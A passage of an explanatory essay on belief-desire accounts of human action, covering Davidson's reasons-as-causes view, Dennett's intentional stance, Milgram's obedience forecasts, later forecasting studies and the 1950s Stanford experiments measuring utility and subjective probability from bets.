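# Belief-desire models of human action: how well they predict behaviour and how they are tested

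## What the belief-desire account claims and what would count as a test

The belief-desire account holds that a person acts intentionally because they want something and believe that the act will bring it about. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and versions of it appear in Hume, Freud and modern economics, which represents wants and beliefs as numbers. It is also close to how everyone explains other people's behaviour, by what those people want and believe. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology.

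The philosopher Stephen Stich gives an everyday example in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978). Jones is watching television and clutching a lottery ticket. When the announcer reads out the winning number, Jones jumps up and rushes to the telephone. He believes that his ticket has won and that he has to contact the lottery commission promptly to collect the prize, and he very much wants to collect it.

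This explanation is easy to follow, but it is much harder to say what Jones could have done that would count against it. If he had stayed in his chair, an observer could have said that he misheard the number, or that he cares less about money than he lets on. Critics therefore object that no behaviour could ever refute the account. They are right about single observations, but the objection is much weaker against experiments that establish beforehand what a person wants and believes.

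### Reasons as causes

The modern form of the account comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson calls the pair behind an action its "primary reason". It consists of a "pro attitude", meaning a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include much more than desires in the ordinary sense. Moral convictions, social conventions and sudden whims all count, as does a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint in someone who never thinks it would be worth doing. That breadth suits a theory meant to cover all intentional action, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because if anything that moves a person counts as a want, an observer can nearly always find one.

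A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. So a forecast based on someone's reasons is a forecast of their action as they themselves see it.

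Davidson's more contested claim is that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers of the time disagreed. A. I. Melden, for example, held that when a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, the reason explains the movement by redescribing it as signalling, and causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson agreed that the reason redescribes the movement, but thought this left out the most important point, which is that the driver may have had that reason and still raised his arm for a different one.

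In Davidson's sharpest example, someone who wants both to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way poisons him. Suppose either motive would have been enough. Both fit the act, so finding attitudes that make sense of it does not settle which one moved the poisoner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents this gap between having a reason and acting on it as his main ground for treating reasons as causes. Davidson adds that the poisoner may be wrong about which motive it was, particularly when one is more flattering than the other.

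The causal claim matters for testing because an effect normally would not have happened without its cause. If Jones ran to the phone because he thought he had won, we would expect him to have stayed put if he had thought he had lost. The poisoner case shows a limit to this, because there were two motives for killing Charles. If an experimenter removed the motive that caused the poisoning, the other might still lead to Charles's death, and the experimenter would not learn which motive had been the cause. A clean experiment needs a person with only one motive for the act, or with two motives that would lead to visibly different acts.

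Davidson himself raised a further problem with an example. Oedipus is hurrying along the road, intent on killing his father, when an old man blocks his way. Oedipus kills the man so that he can carry on with his plan, without realising that the man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused the killing, yet he did not kill his father intentionally. The desire and the belief have to cause the act in the right way, perhaps through a chain of reasoning, and Davidson doubted that anyone could define "the right way" using only belief, desire and cause.

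### From one reason to a law

To get from explaining Jones to predicting people in general, the account needs a generalisation. The usual one is that if someone wants p and believes that doing A brings about p, then, other things equal, they do A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), whose title uses the Latin for "other things equal", traces a slightly more careful version to Jerry Fodor and William Dray, in which the person believes A to be an *optimal* means to p and *attempts* A. The word "optimal" keeps the law from predicting that Jones will both phone the commission and drive there when either would work. Because the law predicts only an attempt, it also still holds if Jones tries to phone and the line is dead.

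The phrase "other things equal" still has to cover many exceptions. Robert Rupert lists some in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007): the person expects consequences she hates more than she likes the goal, thinks herself incapable of the act, loses sight of the goal, or has a sudden brain haemorrhage. Nobody can give a complete list. A fuller version of the account could include the first two exceptions, because they involve further desires and beliefs, but a haemorrhage falls outside the theory altogether.

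Davidson did not propose the general law, and he did not accept that there is a serious law here. He compared it to the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he gets the chance and no other desire overrides. Unlike a law of falling bodies, the truism does not let us tell in advance whether its conditions hold, or what allowance to make if they don't. Davidson also did not think that causes need such laws. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, even without being able to say which blows break which windows. Stich's thesis is stronger. On his account, it is true that Jones's belief caused the dash to the phone because there are laws connecting beliefs, desires and actions. If no such laws held even roughly, Stich's version would be false, but Davidson's could survive. Davidson's version also predicts much less, so experiments can more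 easily count against Stich's.

What prediction would take, Davidson argued, is a way of weighing all the relevant beliefs and desires against each other. Expected utility theory is the standard attempt. It puts a number on how strongly the agent wants each outcome (its utility) and another on how likely the agent thinks it is (its subjective probability). The expected utility of an option A is then

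$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid A)\,U(o_i)$$

where the $o_i$ are the possible outcomes, $P(o_i \mid A)$ is the probability that the agent gives to outcome $o_i$ if they do A, and $U(o_i)$ is its utility. The prediction is that the agent takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose Jones can phone tonight or wait until Monday. Let the prize be worth 100 to him, no prize 0, and the nuisance of missing the rest of his programme a loss of 2. He thinks that phoning tonight gives him a 95% chance of payment and that waiting gives him 80%. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

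- Phone tonight: $0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times (-2) = 93$
- Wait until Monday: $0.80 \times 100 + 0.20 \times 0 = 80$

So he phones. The unwelcome side effect no longer needs an escape clause, because it is already in the sum. Haemorrhages still do.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Now suppose that Jones hears the number and stays in his chair.

The law implied that he would get up only when combined with the auxiliary assumptions that he wanted the money, thought he had won, and thought waiting was risky, and that nothing interfered. If he stays seated, at least one of these is false, but the observation does not show which. The same problem arises in other sciences. Imre Lakatos pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that some scientific theories rule out an event only if no other factor influences it, and Carl Hempel argued that applying a theory to a particular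 case always involves such a proviso.

The theory can easily be made to fit Jones's behaviour by adjusting either the beliefs or the desires we attribute to him. Perhaps he thinks a claim on Monday is just as safe. If we raise his probability for waiting from 0.80 to 0.95, waiting scores 95 against 93 for phoning, so the theory now gives the right answer. Any probability above 0.93 would do. We could instead keep the 0.80 and assume he minds missing the programme more. If missing it takes more than 15 points off the score for phoning, rather than 2, that score falls below 80 and the theory again has him waiting. His behaviour that evening fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which is correct.

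Repairing the explanation of Jones's inaction is legitimate if the repair makes new predictions that can fail, because it then adds to what the theory rules out. If Jones thinks that Monday will do, he should turn up or ring on Monday. Asked about the deadline before anyone mentions his inaction, he should give the wrong date. If a friend reads him the small print, which says that winners must call the same night, he should go to the phone. If he is a television addict, he should stay seated through the small print and get up when the programme ends. These predictions distinguish the two explanations. A repair is empty if it says only that he can't really have wanted the money, and the only evidence that he lacked the desire is the inaction it is meant to explain.

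Marc Lange, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the empty kind to someone who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds a condition after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that she never committed herself to anything.

Several philosophers have tried to turn this into a rule. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that an "other things equal" law is respectable if, whenever it fails, some factor explains the failure and there is evidence for that factor apart from the failure. This rule is too lenient. John Earman and John Roberts give the example of a bogus law that, other things equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Every sphere that fails to conduct has a molecular structure that explains why, and a chemist can check that structure independently. The bogus law therefore satisfies the rule,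 even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting. A belief-desire explanation needs both independent evidence for whatever explains its failures and evidence that the want and the belief make a difference to what people do. The friend with the small print provides some of the latter by changing a belief and watching what happens.

Experimenters try to fix the auxiliary assumptions before the subject acts, so that they can't adjust them afterwards to excuse a failed prediction. They ask people what they want, tell them the odds, or pay them in money. Each method requires further assumptions. An experimenter who tells the subject the odds must still assume that he believes them, and one who pays him in money must assume that twice the cash is worth twice as much to him. Davidson thought neither assumption was justified in advance of evidence.

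### Three kinds of test

"Does the account work?" can mean at least three things, and a result that bears on one may not bear on the others.

One test is whether the account forecasts behaviour. The researcher states what people want and believe, derives what they will do and counts the correct forecasts. But a correct forecast may not depend on beliefs and desires at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives the example of John predicting that Betty will stop at a red light. He might reason that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest. Or he might just know that most drivers stop at red lights, as the philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects. Both methods give the same forecast. To credit the account with it, one needs cases where they would give different forecasts, such as Betty driving a dying man to hospital. It also helps to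 know how often a simple rule of thumb would have been right.

Another test checks whether choices have the structure the account requires. If people maximise expected utility, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should not also prefer c to a, because no set of utilities can rank the three options that way. This test does not require measuring beforehand what anyone wants, which is a great advantage, but it does require tastes to stay the same while the experimenter collects the choices. Passing is also limited evidence for the account, since someone who always picks the cheapest item on the shelf will choose consistently too, whatever their mental process.

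The remaining question is whether beliefs and desires cause the act. The obvious test is to change one of them and hold everything else fixed. A randomised experiment comes close to this by assigning people to groups at random, altering a belief in one group only, and comparing what the groups do. Random assignment spreads other differences roughly evenly across the groups, so the experimenter need not know what they are. But the treatment may change more than the intended belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new teaching method that beats the old one only because its novelty motivated the teachers. Likewise, telling Jones that the deadline is tonight changes his belief about the deadline and may also make him panic.

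All of these test whether the account is true of people. Other experiments test whether people use the account when they think about each other, and these are easy to mistake for evidence that it is true. The best known is the false-belief test of Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on folk psychology. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Children up to about four typically say the refrigerator, where the chocolate is, while children over five typically say the cupboard, where Maxi thinks it is. On the standard reading, the younger children don't yet understand that a belief can be false, though others think they do understand this but have trouble with the task. Either way, the finding is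 about how children think and doesn't show whether the account is true, since Maxi is a puppet and has no beliefs. People could rely on the account constantly even if it were radically false, as the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett explains what it is to have beliefs in terms of prediction, whereas this section has so far treated beliefs as things that a person has and a forecaster tries to guess. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that having beliefs is simply being a system for which this works reliably and across a great range of behaviour.

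He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical make-up and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The default assumption is that the agent believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available, so a false belief needs a special history. This makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction by positing a false belief, because anyone who says that Jones has the deadline wrong must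 also explain how he came to get it wrong.

One worry is that the stance fits anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. It does add predictive power in chess, where a player usually has very many legal moves, and asking which of them a sensible opponent would consider cuts the list to perhaps half a dozen.

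Dennett's most vivid example is a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers and says, in effect, that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should bring some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate an enormous number of particle interactions, including those behind the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a crash. Dennett holds that the pattern the eavesdropper uses is real, and that the Martian who sees only particles has missed it.

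The rival view is that a belief is a state inside a person that helps to produce behaviour. On this view, two people could behave alike in every situation and still believe different things. For Dennett, by contrast, the best interpretation of their behaviour settles what they believe, whatever else is going on in their heads.

These views differ on what good and bad forecasts show. If beliefs are inner causes, the account could predict people well and still be wrong about what drives them. If Dennett is right, having beliefs just means being steadily predictable in this way, so a person whose conduct defeated every such forecast would have no beliefs. His position is therefore hard to refute with any one person, but evidence about how well the strategy works in general could count against it, because he claims that it works on people almost all the time. He concedes that it cannot predict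 a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, and that there may be no fact about precisely what self-deceived people believe. He supports his claim with examples such as the chess players and Mrs Gardner, but nobody in these examples wrote down forecasts beforehand and counted the misses.

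## Predicting what other people will do: Milgram's experiments and later forecasting studies

Jerry Fodor thought that everyday life had already tested the belief-desire account. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he imagines a stranger ringing him in New York from Arizona to invite him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will be on. Days later he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. If either of them fails to appear, the most likely cause is a problem with the airline. Fodor holds that people predict each other this well all the time, and that they overlook it because only the failures attract attention. He adds that someone who wanted to know where his body will be next Thursday could find out by asking him, but not by using mechanics.

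He also uses this success to answer the charge that "other things equal" makes the law empty. People base predictions on such generalisations, and the predictions very often come true. That would be odd if the generalisations ruled nothing out.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, accepts that ordinary people predict each other remarkably well, but denies that this is a good reason to believe folk psychology. He argues that the theory explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. In his view it has also made little progress, since we explain conduct hardly any better than Sophocles did. People now apply it to fewer things, having once explained the wind and the sea by their moods too. He concludes that the theory may be radically false, and suspects that its successes owe more to "selective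 application and forced interpretation" than to insight.

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that a theory of why people act need not also explain sleep. Critics once held optics back by faulting early theories of light for failing to explain facts that turned out to concern the eye and the mind. In response to the charge that folk psychology has stagnated, Horgan and Woodward suggest that Europeans used to explain conduct mostly by fixed character, and now appeal more to circumstances and unconscious motives. They add that someone who explains a friend's behaviour is applying causal knowledge, as a detective does, and isn't trying to discover new laws. Everyday causal explanations such as "the rock broke the pot" have also gone a thousand years without improving, and that hasn't made them false.

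The reply about sleep seems right. Psychologists' later work with the concepts also supports the reply about stagnation. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, compares "belief" and "intention" to "time", an everyday word that physicists adopted and refined. But neither reply addresses Churchland's suspicion about selective application. If people remember successful predictions, such as the airport meetings, and explain away the failures, the theory will seem to predict well whether or not it does. Testing it requires people to write down their forecasts before they know the outcomes.

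### Milgram's forecasters

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men at Yale, aged 20 to 50 and from in and around New Haven, for what he called a study of memory (*Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 1963). Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and a trained accomplice the "learner". The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher was told to test him on word pairs and give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" through "Danger: Severe Shock" to "XXX". The shocks were fake, apart from a 45-volt sample that each teacher received himself.

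At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter gave, in order, up to four fixed replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

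Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology and asked them how 100 Americans of various occupations would behave in it. Their estimates of how many would continue to 450 volts ranged from zero to three and averaged 1.2. When he ran the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) did so, and none stopped before 300 volts.

Psychiatrists did no better. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* reports that they expected most people to go no further than 150 volts, 4% to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. These forecasts shouldn't be compared directly with the 1963 results, because they were for a version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. The article reports that 25 of 40 subjects obeyed in that version, which is hardly different from the 1963 result.

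### Which part of the forecast was wrong

The forecasters presumably reasoned that ordinary people don't want to hurt a stranger, would believe they were hurting one, and would therefore stop. Most participants didn't stop, so either the law connecting wants and beliefs to action was false or the forecasters were wrong about what participants wanted or believed.

A small model shows how many ways there were to go wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the shock really harming the learner, $h$ how much he minds harming him, and $c$ how much he minds defying the experimenter. If he maximises expected utility, he continues as long as

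$$p \times h < c$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $h$ is 100 and $c$ is 20. A teacher who is certain of the harm stops, since 100 is more than 20. A teacher who thinks there is only a 10% chance of harm continues, since 10 is less than 20. A teacher who is certain of the harm also continues if $c$ is 120 instead. The forecasters could have overestimated $p$, underestimated $c$, or both, and neither mistake would show that the law is false.

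As with Jones in his chair, though, blaming either mistake takes separate evidence about what the men believed and wanted.

Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, his subjects believed the shocks were real. When asked afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been for the person receiving them, they gave an average rating of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But the question presupposed that the shocks were real, so it was a poor way to identify subjects who doubted this.

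Milgram's archive contained better evidence. In an unpublished study, his assistant, Taketo Murata, compared how far subjects went with how firmly they believed that the learner was in pain. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed that study and reports that subjects who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average in 18 of the experiment's 23 variations. If belief made no difference and each variation were equally likely to go either way, full believers would give lower shocks in 18 or more variations about once in 190 tries.

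Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, adds figures from the 656 questionnaires behind the reanalysis. Across all the variations, 56% of subjects defied the experimenter at some point. According to Perry, subjects who believed the shocks were real were about two and a half times as likely to do so as the rest. The account predicts a difference in this direction, since a lower $p$ makes it easier to go on.

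Subjects filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, when a man who had gone up to 450 volts had good reason to decide that he had never really thought the shocks were real. His obedience may therefore have led him to profess doubt, rather than doubt having led him to obey. The same problem affects the interviews that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, 46 with obedient subjects. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of their findings, the most common explanation among obedient subjects, given by 72%, was that the learner hadn't really been harmed. Just under 60% said that they had been following instructions.

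A subject who trusted the experimenter could also have believed that the shocks were real and that the learner was "not really harmed", because the experimenter said the shocks might be painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. Dennett requires a false belief to have an explanation of how it arose, and what the experimenter said provides one here.

Doubt didn't always lead to obedience, either. In a transcript in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, a teacher refuses to go on while insisting that he doesn't believe the learner is getting the shocks. When the experimenter asks why he won't continue in that case, he says that he doesn't want to take a chance. In the model, he has a low $p$ and a very high $h$. Expected utility theory would predict this behaviour in some people, while a cruder rule such as "doubters obey" would wrongly predict that he'd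 continue.

Disbelief in the shocks probably explains part of the gap between forecast and result, but is unlikely to explain most of it. The students' average forecast implies about half a person in 40 going to the end. For that forecast to be right about the subjects who believed in the shocks, nearly all of the 26 who went to the end would have to have been doubters. Yet Milgram describes subjects sweating, trembling, stuttering and digging their fingernails into their flesh, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter, which would be unusual behaviour for people who were sure that nobody was being hurt.

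So the forecasters probably also misjudged how hard the men would find it to defy the experimenter. Milgram never measured this beforehand, but his variations on the experiment provide some evidence. Scientific American reports that obedience fell below 20% when two other supposed participants refused to continue, and that nobody reached 450 volts when two authorities gave conflicting orders. Obedience was 40% when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner and watched. The first two changes plausibly make defiance easier, and the last makes the harm harder to doubt or ignore. Obedience fell in each case, as the belief-desire model would predict. However, this explanation was fitted to known results, and the evidence would be stronger if someone had used the model to forecast the percentages.

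Researchers are still revising their account of what the subjects believed. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes work by David Kaposi of the Open University that questions another common assumption, that those who went to the end believed they were taking part in an orderly scientific procedure.

This counts against Fodor's confidence, at least outside familiar settings, though it doesn't refute the law. The students had a full description of the situation and time to think, and they agreed with one another, but they still couldn't supply the wants and beliefs needed to get the right answer from the law.

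### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Milgram chose a situation whose outcome surprised nearly everyone, so it is a bad guide to how often people are surprised. Later researchers asked forecasters to predict many outcomes at once and scored every prediction.

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately, as many times as they could. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned them to 18 groups with different incentives. Some earned nothing extra, some earned various rates per point, some earned money for a charity, and others got only a psychological nudge, such as hearing how well other people had done. The experts saw the average results for three groups and predicted the other 15.

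As a group, the experts did well. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. But that average beat 96% of the individual experts, because their errors partly cancelled out. Individual accuracy is more relevant to daily life, where there is usually only one forecaster. More senior or more cited experts were no more accurate than the others. Experts had smaller errors than non-experts such as students, but were no better at ranking the incentives.

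People worked harder for a very small payment than for none, although a sizeable share of the experts had expected the payment to backfire and make them work less. Those experts had a respectable psychological theory behind them, which holds that a trivial payment spoils the pleasure of doing something freely. But anyone would have predicted the actual result from the simple thought that people wanted the money and believed pressing keys would get it.

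Katherine Milkman and colleagues obtained a much worse result in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). They simultaneously tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed the programmes, which combined reminders, planning and small rewards in different ways. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered a bonus of a few cents for returning after a missed workout.

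Milkman's team then asked outside judges, including members of the public, professors of public health and professionals in applied behavioural science, to estimate how well the programmes would work. Their estimates had essentially no correlation with the programmes' actual results.

This task was much harder than forecasting the key presses. DellaVigna and Pope's incentives ranged from nothing to generous pay and produced large differences, whereas Milkman's programmes were mostly similar to one another. The 61,293 participants were also spread over so many groups that each had only about 1,100 members on average, so chance had a good deal of influence on the final order and even an ideal forecaster would have fallen well short of a perfect score.

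The two studies suggest that people can predict the effects of large differences in what participants are offered, but are poor at predicting the effects of small ones. They provide limited evidence about the belief-desire account, because the forecasters predicted group averages and nobody asked them what any participant wanted or believed. An expert who had read enough similar experiments could have predicted well by remembering their results.

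### Predicting without beliefs and desires

The same doubt applies to Fodor's airport. *Is folk psychology predictive?*, a post on a forum run by the philosophy site PhilPapers, argues that people rarely if ever predict each other by working out beliefs and desires. Instead, they know that pedestrians look both ways before crossing, that a good chess player will take an undefended rook, and that someone who has agreed to meet at ten will generally be there at ten. The post asks for one real example of a successful prediction that couldn't have been made in one of these ways. It still holds that beliefs and desires are important, but not for prediction. *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1993) mentions philosophers with a similar view, who say that people talk about beliefs and desires mainly to promise, warn, congratulate and so on.

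Fodor's host could have relied on the rule that people mostly do what they say they will. Fodor cites this rule and counts it as part of folk psychology because it connects what people say with what they intend, but the host could apply it without asking why Fodor wants to give the lecture. Similarly, a passenger can use a bus driver's role to predict that the driver will stop at the next stop, without knowing the driver's personal goals.

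There is also a positive reason to think that we can't predict actions from beliefs and desires alone. In *Folk Psychology*, Morton imagines someone who wants a small coffee and has the money for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy one and drink half, buy one and sell half, or wait for somebody else to buy one and offer to pay for half of it. These and indefinitely many other actions make sense given what she wants and believes. Morton thinks that we narrow them down by expecting others to reason as we would. A driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead expects that car to brake and swerve, because that is what she would do.

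Philosophers call this simulation. It is less of a rival to the belief-desire account than the rule about keeping appointments is, because the driver still has to consider what the other driver can see and wants to avoid. Simulation may also help explain why Milgram's forecasters underestimated obedience. A student at a desk can easily imagine refusing to continue, because no experimenter is standing behind him.

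Rules about roles and norms would not clearly have predicted Milgram's result better, because familiar rules can conflict. Milgram begins from the observation that people ordinarily obey a legitimate authority. A forecast based on that rule would have been much closer than the psychiatrists' forecast of a "pathological fringe", which seems to rest on character. But "people don't torture strangers" is an equally familiar rule and leads to the opposite prediction. The charge of explaining everything in hindsight therefore also applies to someone who explains the result by the norm of obedience, because they choose the norm after seeing what happened, just as a defender of the law can choose the desires.

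To separate them, an experimenter needs a situation where habits, roles and character don't help predict what a person does, and where the action depends on a particular combination of want and belief. Suppose one closed box holds chocolate and another holds crisps. The experimenter recruits people who like both, and makes each person want one by first feeding them plenty of the other. She then tells each person, at random, that the chocolate is on the left or on the right, and lets them open one box.

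| Wants | Believes the chocolate is on the | Should open |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Left | Left |
| Chocolate | Right | Right |
| Crisps | Left | Right |
| Crisps | Right | Left |

Separate forecasters then predict which box each person will open. Some get a file on the person's job, personality and past choices. Others learn only what the person wants or only what the person believes, and a final group learns both. If the four combinations are equally common, knowing only the want or only the belief doesn't help. Half of those who want chocolate, for example, should open the left box and half the right. The file shouldn't help much either, since the experimenter assigned wants and beliefs at random. Only forecasters who know both and combine them should do better than chance.

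The belief-desire law says that people go where they think the thing they want is. The rival would concede the point by replying that these forecasters are using this as one more rule of thumb. If forecasters who knew both what people wanted and what they believed did no better than the others, either people don't act on wants and beliefs in this way or the forecasters don't know how to use that information. The experimenter could tell which by checking whether the people opened the boxes listed in the table.

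The account would very probably pass this test, but that wouldn't show how much of ordinary prediction is like the boxes and how much is like the bus driver. To find out, researchers would have to follow people through ordinary weeks and ask forecasters to predict what each person will do next, giving some forecasters only the person's routine and others the person's current wants and beliefs as well. The routine would probably be enough on most days, but the extra information should matter when, say, Fodor has written down the wrong date. His host, going by the agreement, would drive to the airport on Tuesday, while a friend who had seen Fodor's diary would know to wait until Wednesday.

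## Measuring belief and desire from choices among bets: the Stanford experiments of the 1950s

The test with the chocolate and crisps works because the experimenter settles beforehand what each person wants and believes. An observer who sees only someone's choices faces the same problem as with Jones in his chair. A man who turns down a bet that would win him 6¢ on heads and lose him 5¢ on tails may think tails is more likely, or he may mind losing 5¢ more than he would enjoy winning 6¢. The observer could work out his probabilities if she knew his utilities, or the reverse, but she can't work out either from his refusal alone.

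Early experimenters made an assumption about either their subjects' probabilities or their utilities so that they could calculate the other. Mosteller and Nogee, who offered small bets to Harvard undergraduates and National Guardsmen, assumed that their subjects' probabilities matched the true odds, and calculated utilities. Preston and Baratta assumed that ten cents is worth exactly twice as much to a person as five, and calculated probabilities. Davidson, the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes set out to avoid both assumptions in their experiment at Stanford, which they reported in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955).

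### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined a solution in the 1920s, which Davidson later explained with a bet on rain. A man chooses between two options. The first gives him $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the second swaps the two. He will take the first if he thinks rain more likely than not, and the second if he thinks it less likely. If he has no preference between the options, he must think rain and no rain equally likely. The observer needs to know only that he prefers the money to the kick, not by how much.

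In symbols, let $E$ be rain, $\bar{E}$ no rain, and $x$ and $y$ the two outcomes. If he maximises expected utility, he is indifferent when

$$P(E)\,U(x) + P(\bar{E})\,U(y) = P(E)\,U(y) + P(\bar{E})\,U(x)$$

which rearranges to

$$\big(P(E) - P(\bar{E})\big)\big(U(x) - U(y)\big) = 0$$

He prefers one outcome to the other, so the second bracket isn't zero and the two probabilities must be equal.

With such an event in hand, the observer can measure wants. She offers him bets on it, such as $x$ or $y$ against $w$ or $z$. Every outcome has the same probability, so the probabilities cancel, and he is indifferent when

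$$U(x) + U(y) = U(w) + U(z)$$

The experimenter can place sums of money on a scale of utility by finding enough pairs of bets between which the subject is indifferent. She can then offer him bets on other events and use these utilities to solve for the probabilities he assigns to those events.

The method assumes that the subject maximises expected utility, which is the claim it is meant to test. It can therefore test that claim only if it yields more equations than are needed to measure the subject's beliefs and desires.

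### Nineteen students and a nonsense die

Davidson and his co-authors found it surprisingly hard to find an event that people treated as equally likely to happen or not. They tried a coin, odd against even numbers on a die, and whether two coins matched, but each time most subjects favoured one outcome. They succeeded with a special die that had the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 subjects treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within a cent.

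The subjects were male students who had signed up for odd jobs at a dollar an hour and expected to spend two hours stapling. The experimenters offered them the chance to gamble with their $2 wages instead, and warned them that anyone who lost all of it would have to staple unpaid for the rest of the session. Only one student declined. Subjects who won or lost several times in a row became too hopeful or too gloomy and changed their choices, so after the opening bets the experimenters collected all the remaining choices before rolling the dice.

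They gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of 1. These numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. They then looked for a loss, $c$, that would make "win 6¢ or lose $c$" as good to the subject as losing 4¢ whatever happened. The sure loss has a utility of −1 under either outcome, for a total of −2, so $1 + U(c) = -2$ and $U(c) = -3$. The subject always had to pick one option, so they varied $c$ until he switched, which determined its value to within a cent. Three more steps of the same kind gave three more amounts. The table shows the amounts for Subject 1 and for someone who cares only about the average payout.

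| Bet | Bet it has to match | Utility found | Subject 1 | Money-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 6¢ or lose $c$ | Lose 4¢ either way | $U(c) = -3$ | lose 10–11¢ | lose 14¢ |
| Win $d$ or lose $c$ | Win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | $U(d) = 3$ | win 11–12¢ | win 16¢ |
| Win $d$ or lose $f$ | Win 6¢ or lose $c$ | $U(f) = -5$ | lose 15–18¢ | lose 24¢ |
| Win $g$ or lose $f$ | Win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | $U(g) = 5$ | win 14–18¢ | win 26¢ |

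Almost anyone will switch somewhere, and any switching point gives a number, so the procedure has tested nothing so far. The experimenters therefore made four checks using other pairs of bets that should balance if the numbers are right. For example, "win $g$ or lose $c$" should match "win $d$ or lose 4¢", because 5 − 3 = 3 − 1. Of the 19 subjects, 15 passed all four checks. Two of the four who failed hadn't wanted to gamble with their pay and would have preferred the stapling. The other two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

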